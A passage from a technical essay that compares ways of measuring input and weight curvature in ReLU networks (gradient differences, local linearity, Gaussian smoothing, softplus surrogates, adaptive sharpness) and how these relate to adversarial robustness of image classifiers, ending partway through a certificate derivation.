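A step of length r can raise the quadratic by at most ‖g‖r through the slope and ½νr² through the curvature. Setting the sum of these maxima equal to c and solving for r gives the lower bound on the left-hand side. The right-hand side is the distance an attacker needs when moving along u.

When c = 1 and ‖g‖ = 1, an attacker has to move a distance of 1 if the surface has no curvature. With curvature, the lower bound on that distance is about 0.95 at ν = 0.1, 0.73 at ν = 1 and 0.36 at ν = 10.

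The lower bound also depends on the gradient. If ν stays at 1 and ‖g‖ falls to 0.5, the bound rises from 0.73 to 1.00, the same increase as if the curvature were removed instead. The bound therefore ranks networks by curvature only if their gradients and margins are equal, and retraining with a different activation can change all three.

The bounds are tighter when the gradient is more closely aligned with u. On CIFAR-10, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured an average |gᵀu|/‖g‖ of 0.43 for an ordinary network and 0.90 after fine-tuning on adversarial examples. If c, ‖g‖ and ν all equal 1, the lower bound is 0.73 for both networks, and the upper bound is 1.05 for the ordinary network and 0.78 for the fine-tuned one.

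The length ‖r\*‖ is Euclidean, whereas the usual budget limits the change to each colour value separately. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and changing all of them by 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 1.74. The lower bound would have to exceed 1.74 to rule out every attack within the budget, and the guarantee would hold only as far as the quadratic approximation does.

### From the activation to the input Hessian

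Singla and colleagues combine this bound with the two-layer Hessian given earlier. Written neuron by neuron, with wᵢ for the incoming weights of neuron i and vᵢ for its outgoing weight, that Hessian is

∇²f(x) = Σᵢ vᵢ · σ″(wᵢ·x) · wᵢwᵢᵀ

Each neuron adds curvature along its own weight vector, in proportion to σ″ at its current input. A higher peak in σ″ doesn't guarantee a larger Hessian, even with the weights fixed, because few neurons have inputs exactly at the peak. GELU's second derivative has a higher peak than SiLU's (0.80 against 0.50), but at a neuron input of 1 it is lower (0.24 against 0.30).

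Singla and colleagues support their intuition with ResNet-18 eigenvalues computed only for smooth activations. For non-smooth activations, they say only that they expect similar results, so the eigenvalues do not directly support treating |1 − k| as a curvature.

### What the Hessian of a ReLU network leaves out

For ReLU and LeakyReLU, σ″ is zero away from the kink, so every term in the sum is zero for almost every image, however close some neurons are to switching. As ν goes to zero, the lower bound becomes c/‖g‖, the distance at which a straight-line extrapolation reaches the threshold. That distance is correct only if the attacker crosses no kink on the way, and the Hessian does not show where the next kink is.

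The function f(x) = ReLU(x − 0.5) has zero slope and zero second derivative at x = 0, so extrapolating from that point gives zero everywhere, but f reaches 0.3 at x = 0.8. The change in slope per unit step, [f′(h) − f′(0)]/h, detects the kink only if the step crosses it, so it is 0 for h = 0.1. Past the kink, its value still depends on h, falling from 1.67 at h = 0.6 to 1 at h = 1 and 0.5 at h = 2. Any substitute for the second derivative needs a chosen step length, and for robustness the natural choice is the distance an attacker can move the input.

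The Hessian of the loss can be misleading here because cross-entropy is curved, which makes the Hessian nonzero even where the network's output is linear. With two classes, output f and probability p for the correct class, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−f)), and within one linear region the largest eigenvalue of its input Hessian is p(1 − p)‖∇f‖². This eigenvalue depends on the network's slope and confidence, but not on its kinks. For ‖∇f‖ = 2, it is 1.0 at p = 0.5 and 0.04 at p = 0.99.

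Researchers still use this eigenvalue to measure flatness. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) averaged it over 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images to compare ResNet-18 models trained with and without a new loss function. The new loss generally gave smaller eigenvalues and, for most training methods, higher robust accuracy. With ten-step PGD training, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.33% to 49.91%.

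A standard ResNet-18 uses ReLU, so if automatic differentiation supplies the second derivatives, the eigenvalues reflect only slope and confidence. You and Lee prove that the Hessian of cross-entropy with respect to the logits (the network's raw output scores) has a norm of at most 1/2, so an eigenvalue computed this way is at most half the squared norm of the matrix of first derivatives from image to logits. Their loss penalizes changes in the logits under attack, so smaller eigenvalues could simply mean that the network is less steep.

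### Differences of gradients over a finite step

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues get around the zero Hessian by comparing gradients at two separate points. For a direction z and a step h, they compute

Hz ≈ [∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)] / h

and keep h finite. They note that the Hessian of a ReLU network's logits is exactly zero, and that a finite step measures how the gradient varies over a larger neighbourhood. Each product costs one extra gradient, and repeated products yield the eigenvalues without anyone having to build the full matrix of 3,072 by 3,072 entries. Averaged over 100 test images, only a few eigenvalues were large, and adversarial fine-tuning greatly reduced them.

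That adversarial training lowers curvature doesn't show that low curvature produces the robustness. To test this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned ordinary networks for 20 epochs with a curvature penalty and no adversarial examples. The penalty, called CURE, is

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

where z is a unit vector along the sign of the gradient, chosen because curvature tends to be high in that direction. It takes two backward passes, compared with about ten for a strong attack. Under a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was as follows.

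| Training | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-28×10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CURE | 36.3% | 41.4% |
| Adversarial training | 43.7% | 45.8% |

Increasing the attack to 100 steps lowered the wider CURE network's accuracy only to 41.1%. CURE therefore gives much of the benefit of adversarial training. But the penalty also falls if all the gradients shrink, which improves the bound on its own, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of curvature.

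CURE's final step size is h = 1.5, and the paper gives pixel values on a scale from 0 to 255. On that scale, a step spread evenly over 3,072 colour values would move each one by 0.027 of a level, a tiny fraction of the eight-level budget. If the networks instead received values between 0 and 1, as is usual, the same step would move each value by 6.9/255, almost the full budget. The 0-to-1 scale fits the stated purpose of a finite step much better.

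Gradient differences can also miss kinks whose changes in slope cancel. The function ReLU(x − 0.3) − ReLU(x − 0.6) has a slope of 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so the gradient difference between those points shows no curvature, even though the function rises by 0.3. CURE checks only one direction for each image, so it can miss kinks along other directions.

The point mass that automatic differentiation omits becomes a problem again when the penalty is used to train a ReLU network. A neuron v·ReLU(wx + b) has slope v·w on its active side. If we penalize the difference between its slopes on the two sides of the kink, automatic differentiation returns the correct gradient for v and w but 0 for b, even though changing b moves the kink. The penalty can therefore lead training to shrink the kink, but it gives no direct signal to move the kink out of the attacker's reach.

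### Local linearity error

Comparing loss values instead of gradients avoids the cancellation. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure how far the loss departs from its tangent anywhere within the budget:

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of | ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δᵀ∇ℓ(x) |

For the function with two cancelling kinks, γ at x = 0 and ε = 1 is 0.3, exactly the rise that the gradient difference missed. The triangle inequality then gives, for every allowed δ,

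|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |δᵀ∇ℓ(x)| + γ(ε, x)

This inequality is exact and requires no quadratic approximation. It needs the gradient only at x, and a ReLU network has a gradient at almost every image. For piecewise linear networks, it links bending to robustness much more soundly than the eigenvalue bound does. Qin and colleagues still trained with softplus, because they considered smoothness necessary for using γ as a penalty.

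The measure takes a lot of computation because finding the maximum requires its own search. Qin and colleagues used 50 gradient steps per measurement. Like an adversarial attack, the search can stop short of the true maximum, so the result is a lower bound. The risk of underestimating the maximum grows as the loss surface becomes more irregular.

Even so, the measure clearly separated weak from strong adversarial training. On the CIFAR-10 training images, γ was around 10 with one or two PGD steps per training batch and around 0.1 with four or more. Training against a weak attack can produce a loss surface so irregular that gradient steps no longer find the perturbations that fool the network, a failure known as gradient obfuscation.

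Qin and colleagues then penalized γ and |δᵀ∇ℓ(x)| together, which they call local linearity regularization (LLR). They compared it with other methods on a wide ResNet with softplus, under increasingly strong attacks:

| Method | Weak attack | Strong attack | Very strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 56.76% | 53.96% | 48.79% |
| TRADES | 51.63% | 50.46% | 49.48% |
| CURE | 48.56% | 47.28% | 45.43% |
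| LLR | 54.24% | 52.99% | 51.13% |

Adversarial training has the highest robust accuracy under the weak attack, and LLR has the highest under the very strong one. The originally published CURE model fell to 37.57% under the very strong attack, eight points below the softplus version. That gap isn't evidence for softplus, because Qin and colleagues attribute the better results of their own versions largely to the learning-rate schedule. These figures measure robust accuracy rather than its drop from the best checkpoint to the final one, so they don't show whether a more linear loss prevents robust overfitting.

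Some fast adversarial training methods still penalize departures from local linearity. One is ELLE-A, which belongs to a line of work on reducing the computation this penalty requires. In You and Lee's comparison, ELLE-A trained a ResNet-18 in 0.97 hours and reached 43.52% accuracy under AutoAttack, whereas ten-step PGD training took 2.34 hours and reached 48.33%.

### Gaussian smoothing with gradients alone

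Another approach is to blur the function slightly and take the Hessian of the blurred version. Averaging Hessians at randomly perturbed copies of the image wouldn't work, because each of them is zero. In *SmoothHess* (2023), Torop, Masoomi and colleagues average the function first and differentiate afterwards. They prove that for a Lipschitz function, one whose steepness has a finite limit,

∇² E[f(x + δ)] = E[ Σ⁻¹ δ ∇f(x + δ)ᵀ ]

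where δ is Gaussian noise with covariance Σ. The right-hand side contains only first derivatives, so ReLU poses no difficulty. The procedure is:

1. Draw n noise vectors and add each one to the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the network's output at every noisy image.
3. Multiply each noise vector, scaled by Σ⁻¹, by the corresponding gradient to form a matrix, and average the matrices.
4. Average the result with its transpose, since a Hessian is symmetric.

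For ReLU(x − 0.5) at x = 0, this gives the density of the noise at 0.5, because the noise spreads out the point mass at the kink. That density is practically 0 when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and 0.35 when it is 1.

Torop and colleagues suggest using noise with a standard deviation of about ε/√d to probe a radius ε around an image with d colour values. In high dimensions, nearly all noise vectors then have a length close to ε. They used the smoothed gradient and Hessian to predict a network's output near an image, and compared the mean squared errors with those of other local approximations. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.25, the error for a class logit was 0.00098 with smoothing, 0.0021 with a softplus surrogate and 0.30 with the unsmoothed gradient alone. Smoothing gave the lowest error in all 18 comparisons across three image datasets.

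The smoothed Hessian also helps an attacker at a Euclidean budget of 0.2, where attacks that used it left 38.5% of CIFAR-10 predictions unchanged, compared with 42.0% for the smoothed gradient alone and 51.5% for the unsmoothed gradient. At a budget of 1.0, the smoothed gradient alone was more effective, leaving 0% unchanged, compared with 4.5% when the attack included the smoothed Hessian.

An average over random noise can still miss a bend that matters to an attacker. A CIFAR-10 noise vector of length 0.5 typically moves the image only 0.009 along any one direction. If a single flat kink lies 0.1 away, that is about 11 standard deviations, so the noise will almost never reach it and the estimate will miss it. An attacker could cross it with a perturbation a fifth as long as the noise vector. For a related reason, Torop and colleagues did not use the ε/√d rule for their attacks. Attacks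 depend on a function's extremes rather than its typical behaviour, so the team chose the noise level using held-out images.

Estimating the full matrix also takes a lot of computation. It has about 9.4 million entries for a CIFAR-10 image and around 10 billion for a typical ImageNet image, and the number of samples required by the accuracy guarantee grows roughly in proportion to d.

### Replacing ReLU with a smooth surrogate

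The easiest method to program is to replace every ReLU in the trained network with the softplus function (1/β)·ln(1 + e^(βz)), as described earlier. The measured curvature is then that of the modified network, and it depends on β.

Because softplus smooths each neuron separately, the total effect on the output is hard to control. Torop and colleagues trained a ReLU network to fit K·x₁·x₂, with K equal to 5, 3, 12 and −10 in the four quadrants. At the origin, symmetric smoothing should give a mixed second derivative of 2.5, the average of the four values. SmoothHess gave about 2.5 for all but the smallest noise levels. The softplus surrogate was close to 2.5 only over a narrow range of β.

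A very large β doesn't solve the problem, because the measured curvature then depends on the few neurons whose inputs happen to fall near their kinks. At β = 1000, the bend is about 0.004 wide. If neuron inputs follow a standard normal distribution, fewer than 1 in 500 fall inside it. The activation's second derivative can reach 250 at those inputs, and the rest contribute almost nothing.

The four substitutes give quite different numbers for ReLU(x − 0.5) at x = 0:

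| Measure | Short scale | Long scale | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0 (h = 0.1) | 1 (h = 1) | One extra gradient per direction |
| Local linearity error | 0 (ε = 0.1) | 0.5 (ε = 1) | A search, such as 50 gradient steps |
| Gaussian smoothing | 0.00001 (s.d. 0.1) | 0.35 (s.d. 1) | Many gradients and a large matrix |
| Softplus surrogate | 0.07 (β = 10) | 0.24 (β = 1) | Second derivatives of an altered network |

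Replacing the activation before training differs from replacing it afterward because the weights adapt to the new activation. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) lists the two as separate ways to reduce input curvature. Low curvature measured after replacing the activation in a trained ReLU network is a property of the surrogate, and the original network still has all its kinks.

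### Normalized curvature and low-curvature networks

All these measures grow if the loss or the output is simply multiplied by a constant. To remove this dependence, Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, divide the norm of the Hessian by the norm of the gradient:

C(x) = ‖∇²f(x)‖ / (‖∇f(x)‖ + ε)

Here f is the loss as a function of the image and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For a chain of one-dimensional layers f₁, f₂, …, f_L, the chain rule splits this quantity into the contributions of the layers:

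|f″/f′| ≤ Σᵢ |fᵢ″/fᵢ′| · (product of |fⱼ′| over the earlier layers j < i)

Srinivas and colleagues include layer i in the printed product, which can't be right. A single softplus layer at zero has f′ = 0.5 and f″ = 0.25, so its normalized curvature is 0.5, which exceeds the printed bound of 0.25. The version for real networks has the same structure, plus a factor for the width of each layer.

The split explains why an activation with low curvature isn't enough. If an earlier layer multiplies its input by ten, every later activation contributes ten times as much. Srinivas and colleagues therefore control both parts. They use a softplus shifted to pass through zero, with a trainable β that they penalize. They also fix the norm of every convolution and fully connected layer at one and limit how much batch normalization can magnify its input. These constraints largely prevent larger weights from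 compensating for a smaller β.

They trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-100 without adversarial examples, except for the adversarially trained comparison. Their standard model used softplus with β = 1000 instead of ReLU. The gradient penalty in the table is a separate method that penalizes the norm of the input gradient. Robust accuracy is accuracy under a Euclidean PGD attack.

| Model | Gradient norm | Normalized curvature | Robust accuracy, budget 0.1 | Robust accuracy, budget 0.2 |
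|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.7 | 270.9 | 37.6% | 16.1% |
| Low-curvature | 22.0 | 69.5 | 39.7% | 17.7% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89.5 | 61.1% | 38.1% |
| Low-curvature and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 25.3 | 63.4% | 42.7% |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 63.8 | 64.7% | 45.0% |

Cutting normalized curvature to about a quarter raised robust accuracy by only about two points, while the gradient penalty alone raised it by more than 20 points. Adding low curvature to the gradient penalty gave another 2.3 points at a budget of 0.1 and 4.6 at 0.2. These results agree with the quadratic bound, in which curvature matters more as the perturbation grows, but a steep network is vulnerable even if it is almost linear.

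The combined method performed almost as well as adversarial training and took about 350 seconds per epoch instead of 500. But the adversarial training was mild, with three attack steps and a perturbation budget of 0.1. For images scaled between 0 and 1, even the larger test budget of 0.2, spread evenly across the image, changes each colour value by less than one level out of 255, so the comparison shows little about the usual budget of eight levels.

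Srinivas and colleagues also found that gradient and Hessian norms were more than ten times larger on test images than on training images, whereas normalized curvature was nearly the same on both. They left the reason open, but the two-class loss suggests one. Within a linear region, the gradient norm is (1 − p)‖∇f‖ and the Hessian norm is p(1 − p)‖∇f‖², where f now stands for the network's output. The factor 1 − p shrinks both towards zero as the network becomes confident on its training images, but it cancels in their ratio, p‖∇f‖. The unnormalized Hessian can therefore make the loss look flat on training images merely because the network has fitted them.

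For a ReLU network, if the Hessian comes from automatic differentiation, the same calculation gives a normalized curvature of p‖∇f‖, which is just the slope of the output times the confidence. This measure leaves out the kinks, and dividing by the gradient norm doesn't correct the omission.

### Recent measures that still need smoothness

Some newer work measures the curvature of the decision boundary, the set of images on which two classes have equal scores, instead of the loss surface. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measure the boundary's principal curvatures, which are how much it bends in each of a set of perpendicular directions. Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't move the boundary, so confidence doesn't affect this measure. They found that adversarial training flattens the boundary and that the training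 method affects its curvature more than the architecture or the test accuracy does. The curvature differed mostly in directions where the boundary is close to the image, and much less in random directions.

Paiton and colleagues say their method corrects errors in earlier estimates of boundary curvature, but they leave non-smooth activations such as ReLU to future work. The boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces joined at creases. Its principal curvatures are zero on every piece, and it bends only at the creases, where their curvature formula doesn't apply.

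Measures that use still higher derivatives have the same difficulty. *The Curvature Rate λ* (Poschl, 2025) measures how fast derivatives grow with their order, estimating λ as the slope of log‖Dⁿf‖ against n. For e^(ax) with a > 0, the nth derivative is aⁿe^(ax), so λ = ln a. For the output of a ReLU network, every derivative from the second onwards is zero almost everywhere, so log‖Dⁿf‖ is undefined there. Applying λ to such a network would require smoothing it first, and the result would again depend on the amount of smoothing.

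## Measuring sharpness over the weights of a network with kinks

A ReLU network's training loss has curvature over the weights even within a linear region, where the output has no curvature over inputs and every activation's second derivative is zero. The weight Hessian therefore gives plausible, nonzero sharpness values without any smoothing. But these values leave out the kinks, and rescaling the weights can change the values without changing what the network computes.

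### The two parts of the weight Hessian

Let θ be the weights, z the vector of network outputs and J the matrix of first derivatives of z with respect to θ. Differentiating the loss twice gives

∇²L = Jᵀ(∇²_z L)J + Σ_c (∂L/∂z_c)·∇²z_c

where ∇² without a subscript means second derivatives with respect to the weights. The first term, the Gauss–Newton part, combines the curvature of the loss function with the network's slopes. The other term contains the network's own second derivatives, each multiplied by ∂L/∂z_c, which reflects the prediction error. For the squared loss ½(f − y)² with one output f, the split is ∇f∇fᵀ + (f − y)∇²f.

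Take a network with a single ReLU neuron, f = w₂·ReLU(w₁x), and set w₁ = w₂ = x = 1 and y = 0. The neuron is active, so f = w₂w₁x = 1 and the error is also 1. The gradient of f with respect to (w₁, w₂) is (w₂x, w₁x) = (1, 1). The only nonzero second derivative of f is the mixed one, which equals x = 1. The Hessian is therefore

[[1, 1], [1, 1]] + 1 · [[0, 1], [1, 0]] = [[1, 2], [2, 1]]

with eigenvalues 3 and −1. As in the earlier example with a linear activation, this curvature comes from the loss function and the product of the weights, since σ″ is zero. The Gauss–Newton part alone has eigenvalues 2 and 0, so it misses the direction in which the loss curves downward. If y were 1, the network would fit its target exactly and the full Hessian would equal the Gauss–Newton part.

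Bolshim and Kugaevskikh give the general rule that when every layer is locally linear in its inputs, the Hessian over activations reduces to its Gauss–Newton part, but the Hessian over weights can still contain mixed terms such as the one above.

Derivatives at a single point still do not account for the kink. Suppose w₁ = −0.1 and y = −1, with w₂ and x still 1. The neuron is now inactive, the loss is 0.5, and the gradient and the Hessian are both zero. Raising w₁ to 0.4 activates the neuron and increases the loss to 0.98, an increase that could not have been predicted from any derivative at the starting point.

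### What the largest eigenvalue can overlook

Many theoretical papers define flatness by the largest eigenvalue of the weight Hessian, because it determines whether gradient descent can settle at a minimum. Near a minimum with curvature λ, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηλ, so the distance grows with every step if λ exceeds 2/η. A larger learning rate therefore restricts training to flatter minima.

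Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, used this definition for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They note that the second derivatives fail to exist only on a set of weights with zero volume, which gradient descent from a random start almost never hits, so the eigenvalue is well defined in practice. However, a network can keep this eigenvalue low while fitting noise.

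A neuron contributes to the Hessian only through the training examples that activate it, and the loss averages over all examples. With 10,000 examples, a neuron with an outgoing weight of 100 that is active on only one contributes about as much to the Gauss–Newton part as a neuron with an outgoing weight of 1 that is active on all of them. Directions that isolate a few examples are easy to find in high dimensions.

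Liang and colleagues observed this in simulations. Gradient descent with a large learning rate produced neurons with large weights that were active on very few inputs, and the mean squared error was about 1.105, compared with about 0.055 with a penalty on the squared weights. They also proved that flatness makes the generalization gap shrink as the number of training examples n grows, but in the worst case no faster than n^(−2/(d+1)) for d input dimensions. With d = 9, halving the gap can take 32 times as much data.

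### Where the activation's second derivative enters

Yu and colleagues used the Hessian's diagonal to connect an activation's peak curvature to sharpness. Their simplest case is a network with one hidden layer, f = Σᵢ vᵢσ(zᵢ) + b, where zᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ + bᵢ, trained with squared loss. Differentiating f by a hidden weight Wᵢⱼ gives vᵢσ′(zᵢ)xⱼ, and differentiating again gives vᵢσ″(zᵢ)xⱼ². The diagonal entry for that weight is therefore

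∂²L/∂Wᵢⱼ² = (vᵢσ′(zᵢ)xⱼ)² + (f − y)·vᵢσ″(zᵢ)xⱼ²

The formula for a hidden bias is the same, with xⱼ replaced by 1. The entry for an output weight vᵢ is σ(zᵢ)², which doesn't involve σ″.

A larger σ″ doesn't always increase the entry. The σ″ term is negative if the error and vᵢ have opposite signs, and zero if the error is zero. Positive and negative terms can also cancel when the loss averages over training examples.

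Yu and colleagues extend the formula to deep networks by summing over the paths from a neuron to the later layers. The extension is exact for up to two hidden layers. With more hidden layers, it omits the cross terms, because it uses a sum of squares over paths instead of the square of the sum, which the chain rule gives. Their main conclusion, that the diagonal depends linearly on the σ″ values, still holds.

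They then measured the diagonal in ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with their three families of smooth activations. The norm of the diagonal was lowest when peak curvature was between 4 and 10, and rose on both sides of that range. Robust accuracy peaked in the same range, so they present the norm as the mechanism linking activation curvature to robustness.

However, they took this measurement on networks trained without attacks. They argue that σ″ matters because the error f − y is typically large during adversarial training, especially in its early and middle stages. Ordinary training on CIFAR-10 usually ends with a much smaller error on the training images. The measurement therefore comes from different networks than the robust accuracies it is meant to explain, and their argument applies less well to ordinary training.

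The left side of the U could also come from poor fitting. For two classes and cross-entropy, with f the output and p the probability of the correct class, the Hessian is

p(1 − p)·∇f∇fᵀ − (1 − p)·∇²f

Like the input Hessian, both parts contain the factor 1 − p and shrink as the network fits its training data. A network that fits less well tends to have a larger Hessian for that reason alone. Yu and colleagues report that clean accuracy falls when peak curvature drops below about 4, which is where the norm starts to rise.

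Their definition of the norm is also inconsistent. They write it as ‖diag(∇²L)/p‖₂, where p is now the number of parameters, and set this equal to √((1/p)·Σₖ Hₖₖ²). The first expression divides the norm by p and the second by √p. For a ResNet-18, with about 11 million parameters, the two differ by a factor of about 3,300. This doesn't affect the U shape, because changing the activation leaves p the same, but it would matter for a comparison between architectures.

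### Gradient penalties with ReLU and GELU

The part of the Hessian that contains the prediction error has a clearer effect on training when the weight updates use the Hessian. A gradient penalty, for example, adds ρ‖∇L‖ to the loss, where ∇L is the gradient with respect to the weights. Differentiating the penalty gives ρ·H∇L/‖∇L‖, so every update includes the product of the Hessian H and the gradient.

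*Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* compared ReLU and GELU under this penalty. Without it, both reached 76.8% test accuracy on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. As ρ increased to 0.1, GELU's accuracy rose and ReLU's fell. The same happened on CIFAR-10 with a wide ResNet.

A further experiment changed only what the software returns for the second derivative. An "augmented ReLU" kept ReLU's values and slopes but returned a Gaussian bump of area 1 as its second derivative instead of 0. A "diminished GELU" kept GELU's values and slopes but returned 0. With the penalty, the augmented ReLU nearly matched ordinary GELU, while the diminished GELU did about as badly as ordinary ReLU. Most of the difference between the two activations therefore came from the point mass that automatic differentiation omits.

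Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) avoids the problem. It moves the weights a short distance uphill, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. For small steps this is nearly equivalent to a gradient penalty, yet it works with both ReLU and GELU. According to the paper, this is because a finite step integrates over the Hessian, so the new gradient includes the effect of any kink the step crossed. The gradient differences that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compute over inputs work for the same reason.

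Adding random noise to the weights during training approximately penalizes the trace of the Hessian, the sum of its diagonal entries. On ImageNet, neither this noise nor an explicit penalty on the full trace improved accuracy much, whereas penalizing only the trace of the Gauss–Newton part improved it by 1.6%. The error-weighted part was therefore useful in the updates, but penalizing it was harmful. These experiments used ordinary training and measured accuracy on unaltered images, so they test how sharpness penalties should treat kinks, not robustness.

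### Rescaling the weights changes the Hessian

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, raised a more basic objection to Hessian-based sharpness. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number changes the Hessian but not the network's function. One can therefore make any minimum as sharp as one likes by rescaling the weights in this way.

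In the one-neuron example with x = 1 and y = 0, replace w₁ = w₂ = 1 with w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1. The output is still ReLU(x) for every x, but the gradient of f with respect to the weights is now (0.1, 10), and the Hessian becomes

[[0.01, 2], [2, 100]]

The largest eigenvalue rises from 3 to about 100. If y = 1, so that both sets of weights are exact minima, it rises from 2 to 100.01. The two networks give the same output on every input, so they have the same test and robust accuracy. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) concludes that rescaling can arbitrarily change the correlation between flatness and generalization.

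In networks with batch normalization, rescaling the weights can also make the loss look flatter. Multiplying the weights before a normalization layer by ten leaves the loss unchanged but divides their block of the Hessian by 100. Weight decay has the opposite effect, because shrinking these weights enlarges their block of the Hessian without changing the function.

A similar ambiguity affects the U shape that Yu and colleagues measured. As shown earlier, v·PSwish_α(w·x) equals (v/α)·SiLU(αw·x). Suppose training found exactly the same function for every α. Compared with the corresponding SiLU network, the diagonal entry for w would then be α² times as large and the entry for v would be 1/α² times as large. With A and B for the SiLU network's two entries, the sum of squares is

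α⁴A² + B²/α⁴

This formula is itself U-shaped in α. Real training doesn't find the same function each time, and ResNet-18 has normalization layers, so the formula doesn't by itself account for the measured curve. But it means that a U-shaped norm can appear even when the networks have all learned the same function.

### The loss increase within a radius

Measuring how much the loss rises when the weights move a finite distance avoids second derivatives altogether. The worst-case version searches for the most harmful change δ within a radius ρ,

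S_max = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + δ) − L(w)

and the average version uses random changes,

S_avg = E[L(w + δ)] − L(w), where each entry of δ is Gaussian with standard deviation ρ

Both measures respond to a kink if the changes to the weights cross it. In the earlier example with an inactive neuron and a Hessian of zero, S_max is 0 for ρ = 0.05 and about 0.53 for ρ = 0.5.

These definitions don't solve the rescaling problem, because a change of 0.1 is small for a weight of 10 and large for a weight of 0.1. Adaptive sharpness measures each change relative to the size of its weight. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) defines the worst-case version by dividing every entry of δ by |wᵢ| before applying the limit ρ. In the average version, entry i of δ has a standard deviation of ρ|wᵢ|.

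They prove that any rescaling of individual weights that preserves the function also preserves both adaptive measures. If a weight is multiplied by ten, the changes allowed for it also become ten times larger, so the search covers the same functions as before. This argument doesn't require derivatives, so it holds across kinks. It also covers the two rescalings that batch normalization allows in a ResNet.

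The next table applies the measures to the running example with y = 0 and ρ = 0.1.

| Measure | w₁ = 1, w₂ = 1 | w₁ = 10, w₂ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | 3 | 100.04 |
| Worst-case loss increase | 0.157 | 1.50 |
| Average loss increase | 0.010 | 0.50 |
| Adaptive worst-case increase | 0.157 | 0.157 |
| Adaptive average increase | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Andriushchenko and colleagues relate these measures to the Hessian when the radius is small and the loss is smooth. The adaptive average is approximately (ρ²/2)·Σᵢ Hᵢᵢwᵢ², because the first-order effects of random changes cancel. The adaptive worst case at a minimum depends on the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with entries Hᵢⱼ|wᵢ||wⱼ|. Away from a minimum, the gradient dominates the worst case, so the worst-case measure can reflect slope in one network and curvature in another, depending on how far training has converged.

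The choice of ρ also determines which kinks the measure can detect. With ρ below 1, an adaptive change can't reverse the sign of any weight. The inactive neuron in the example has only one incoming weight and no bias, so no such change can activate it, and the measure is zero. Neurons with many inputs are less of a problem, because their positive and negative contributions often nearly cancel, and small relative changes to the weights can then flip the sign of the sum.

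Finding the worst case requires a search over the weights, much like an adversarial attack on an image. Andriushchenko and colleagues use Auto-PGD, the adaptive version of PGD from AutoAttack, and find that 20 steps are usually enough. They average the result over small groups of training examples, typically 256 per group, because earlier work had found this version the most predictive.

For an adversarially trained network, the relevant loss is the adversarial loss, so the attack should be recomputed for the changed weights. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) measures average-case and worst-case flatness on this loss and compares them with robust generalization.

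Adaptive sharpness still depends on the overall scale of the output scores. For a linear two-class model with a single weight and output f, the second-order term of the adaptive measure is proportional to p(1 − p)f², which is 0.42 at f = 2, 0.17 at f = 5 and 0.0045 at f = 10. Once the model classifies everything correctly, training can therefore make the loss look flatter just by increasing the weight. Andriushchenko and colleagues correct for this by dividing the scores for each image by their standard deviation across classes. Even with such corrections, in their experiments on ordinary generalization, the measure tended to correlate with training settings such as the learning rate and did not predict test error well.

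### Relative flatness of the last layer

Another approach considers only the last layer, where the loss is smooth even if the rest of the network has kinks. Write φ(x) for the features that enter this layer, w for its weight matrix and ŷ for the predicted probabilities. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, use a measure they call relative sharpness, the squared norm of w times the trace of the Hessian over w. For cross-entropy, they derive the closed form

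κ = ‖w‖² · ‖φ(x)‖² · Σⱼ ŷⱼ(1 − ŷⱼ)

A low κ means high relative flatness. The formula contains no derivatives of the activation, and rescaling between φ and w does not change its value. In the one-neuron example with squared loss, the corresponding quantity w₂²·ReLU(w₁x)² is 1 for both sets of weights.

Walter and colleagues justify looking only at the last layer by noting that ReLU adds no second derivatives away from its kinks, so the curvature over a hidden layer's activations is the output's curvature passed back through the weights. They conclude that the last layer determines the whole network's curvature profile and that any Hessian-based sharpness measure reaches its maximum there.

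That conclusion is too strong. With w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 10 in the running example, the Hessian's diagonal entry is 100 for the first layer and 0.01 for the last. The argument also leaves out the mixed terms between layers, which depend on the prediction error and remain when the output's curvature disappears.

These mixed terms matter most when a network is confidently wrong. For example, with the two-class loss ln(1 + e^(−f)) and w₁ = 1, w₂ = −10 and x = 1, f is −10 and the correct class has a probability of about 0.00005. The last-layer measure, w₂² times the second derivative with respect to w₂, is 0.0045. But the full weight Hessian has eigenvalues close to 1 and −1, almost entirely because of the mixed term.

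### From relative flatness to a robustness certificate

Walter and colleagues use κ to bound how much an attacker can raise the loss. The argument has four steps:

1. If the feature extractor changes by at most L times the distance its input moves, and the features have a norm of at least r, then an input change of length δ alters the features by a relative amount Δ of at most Lδ/r.
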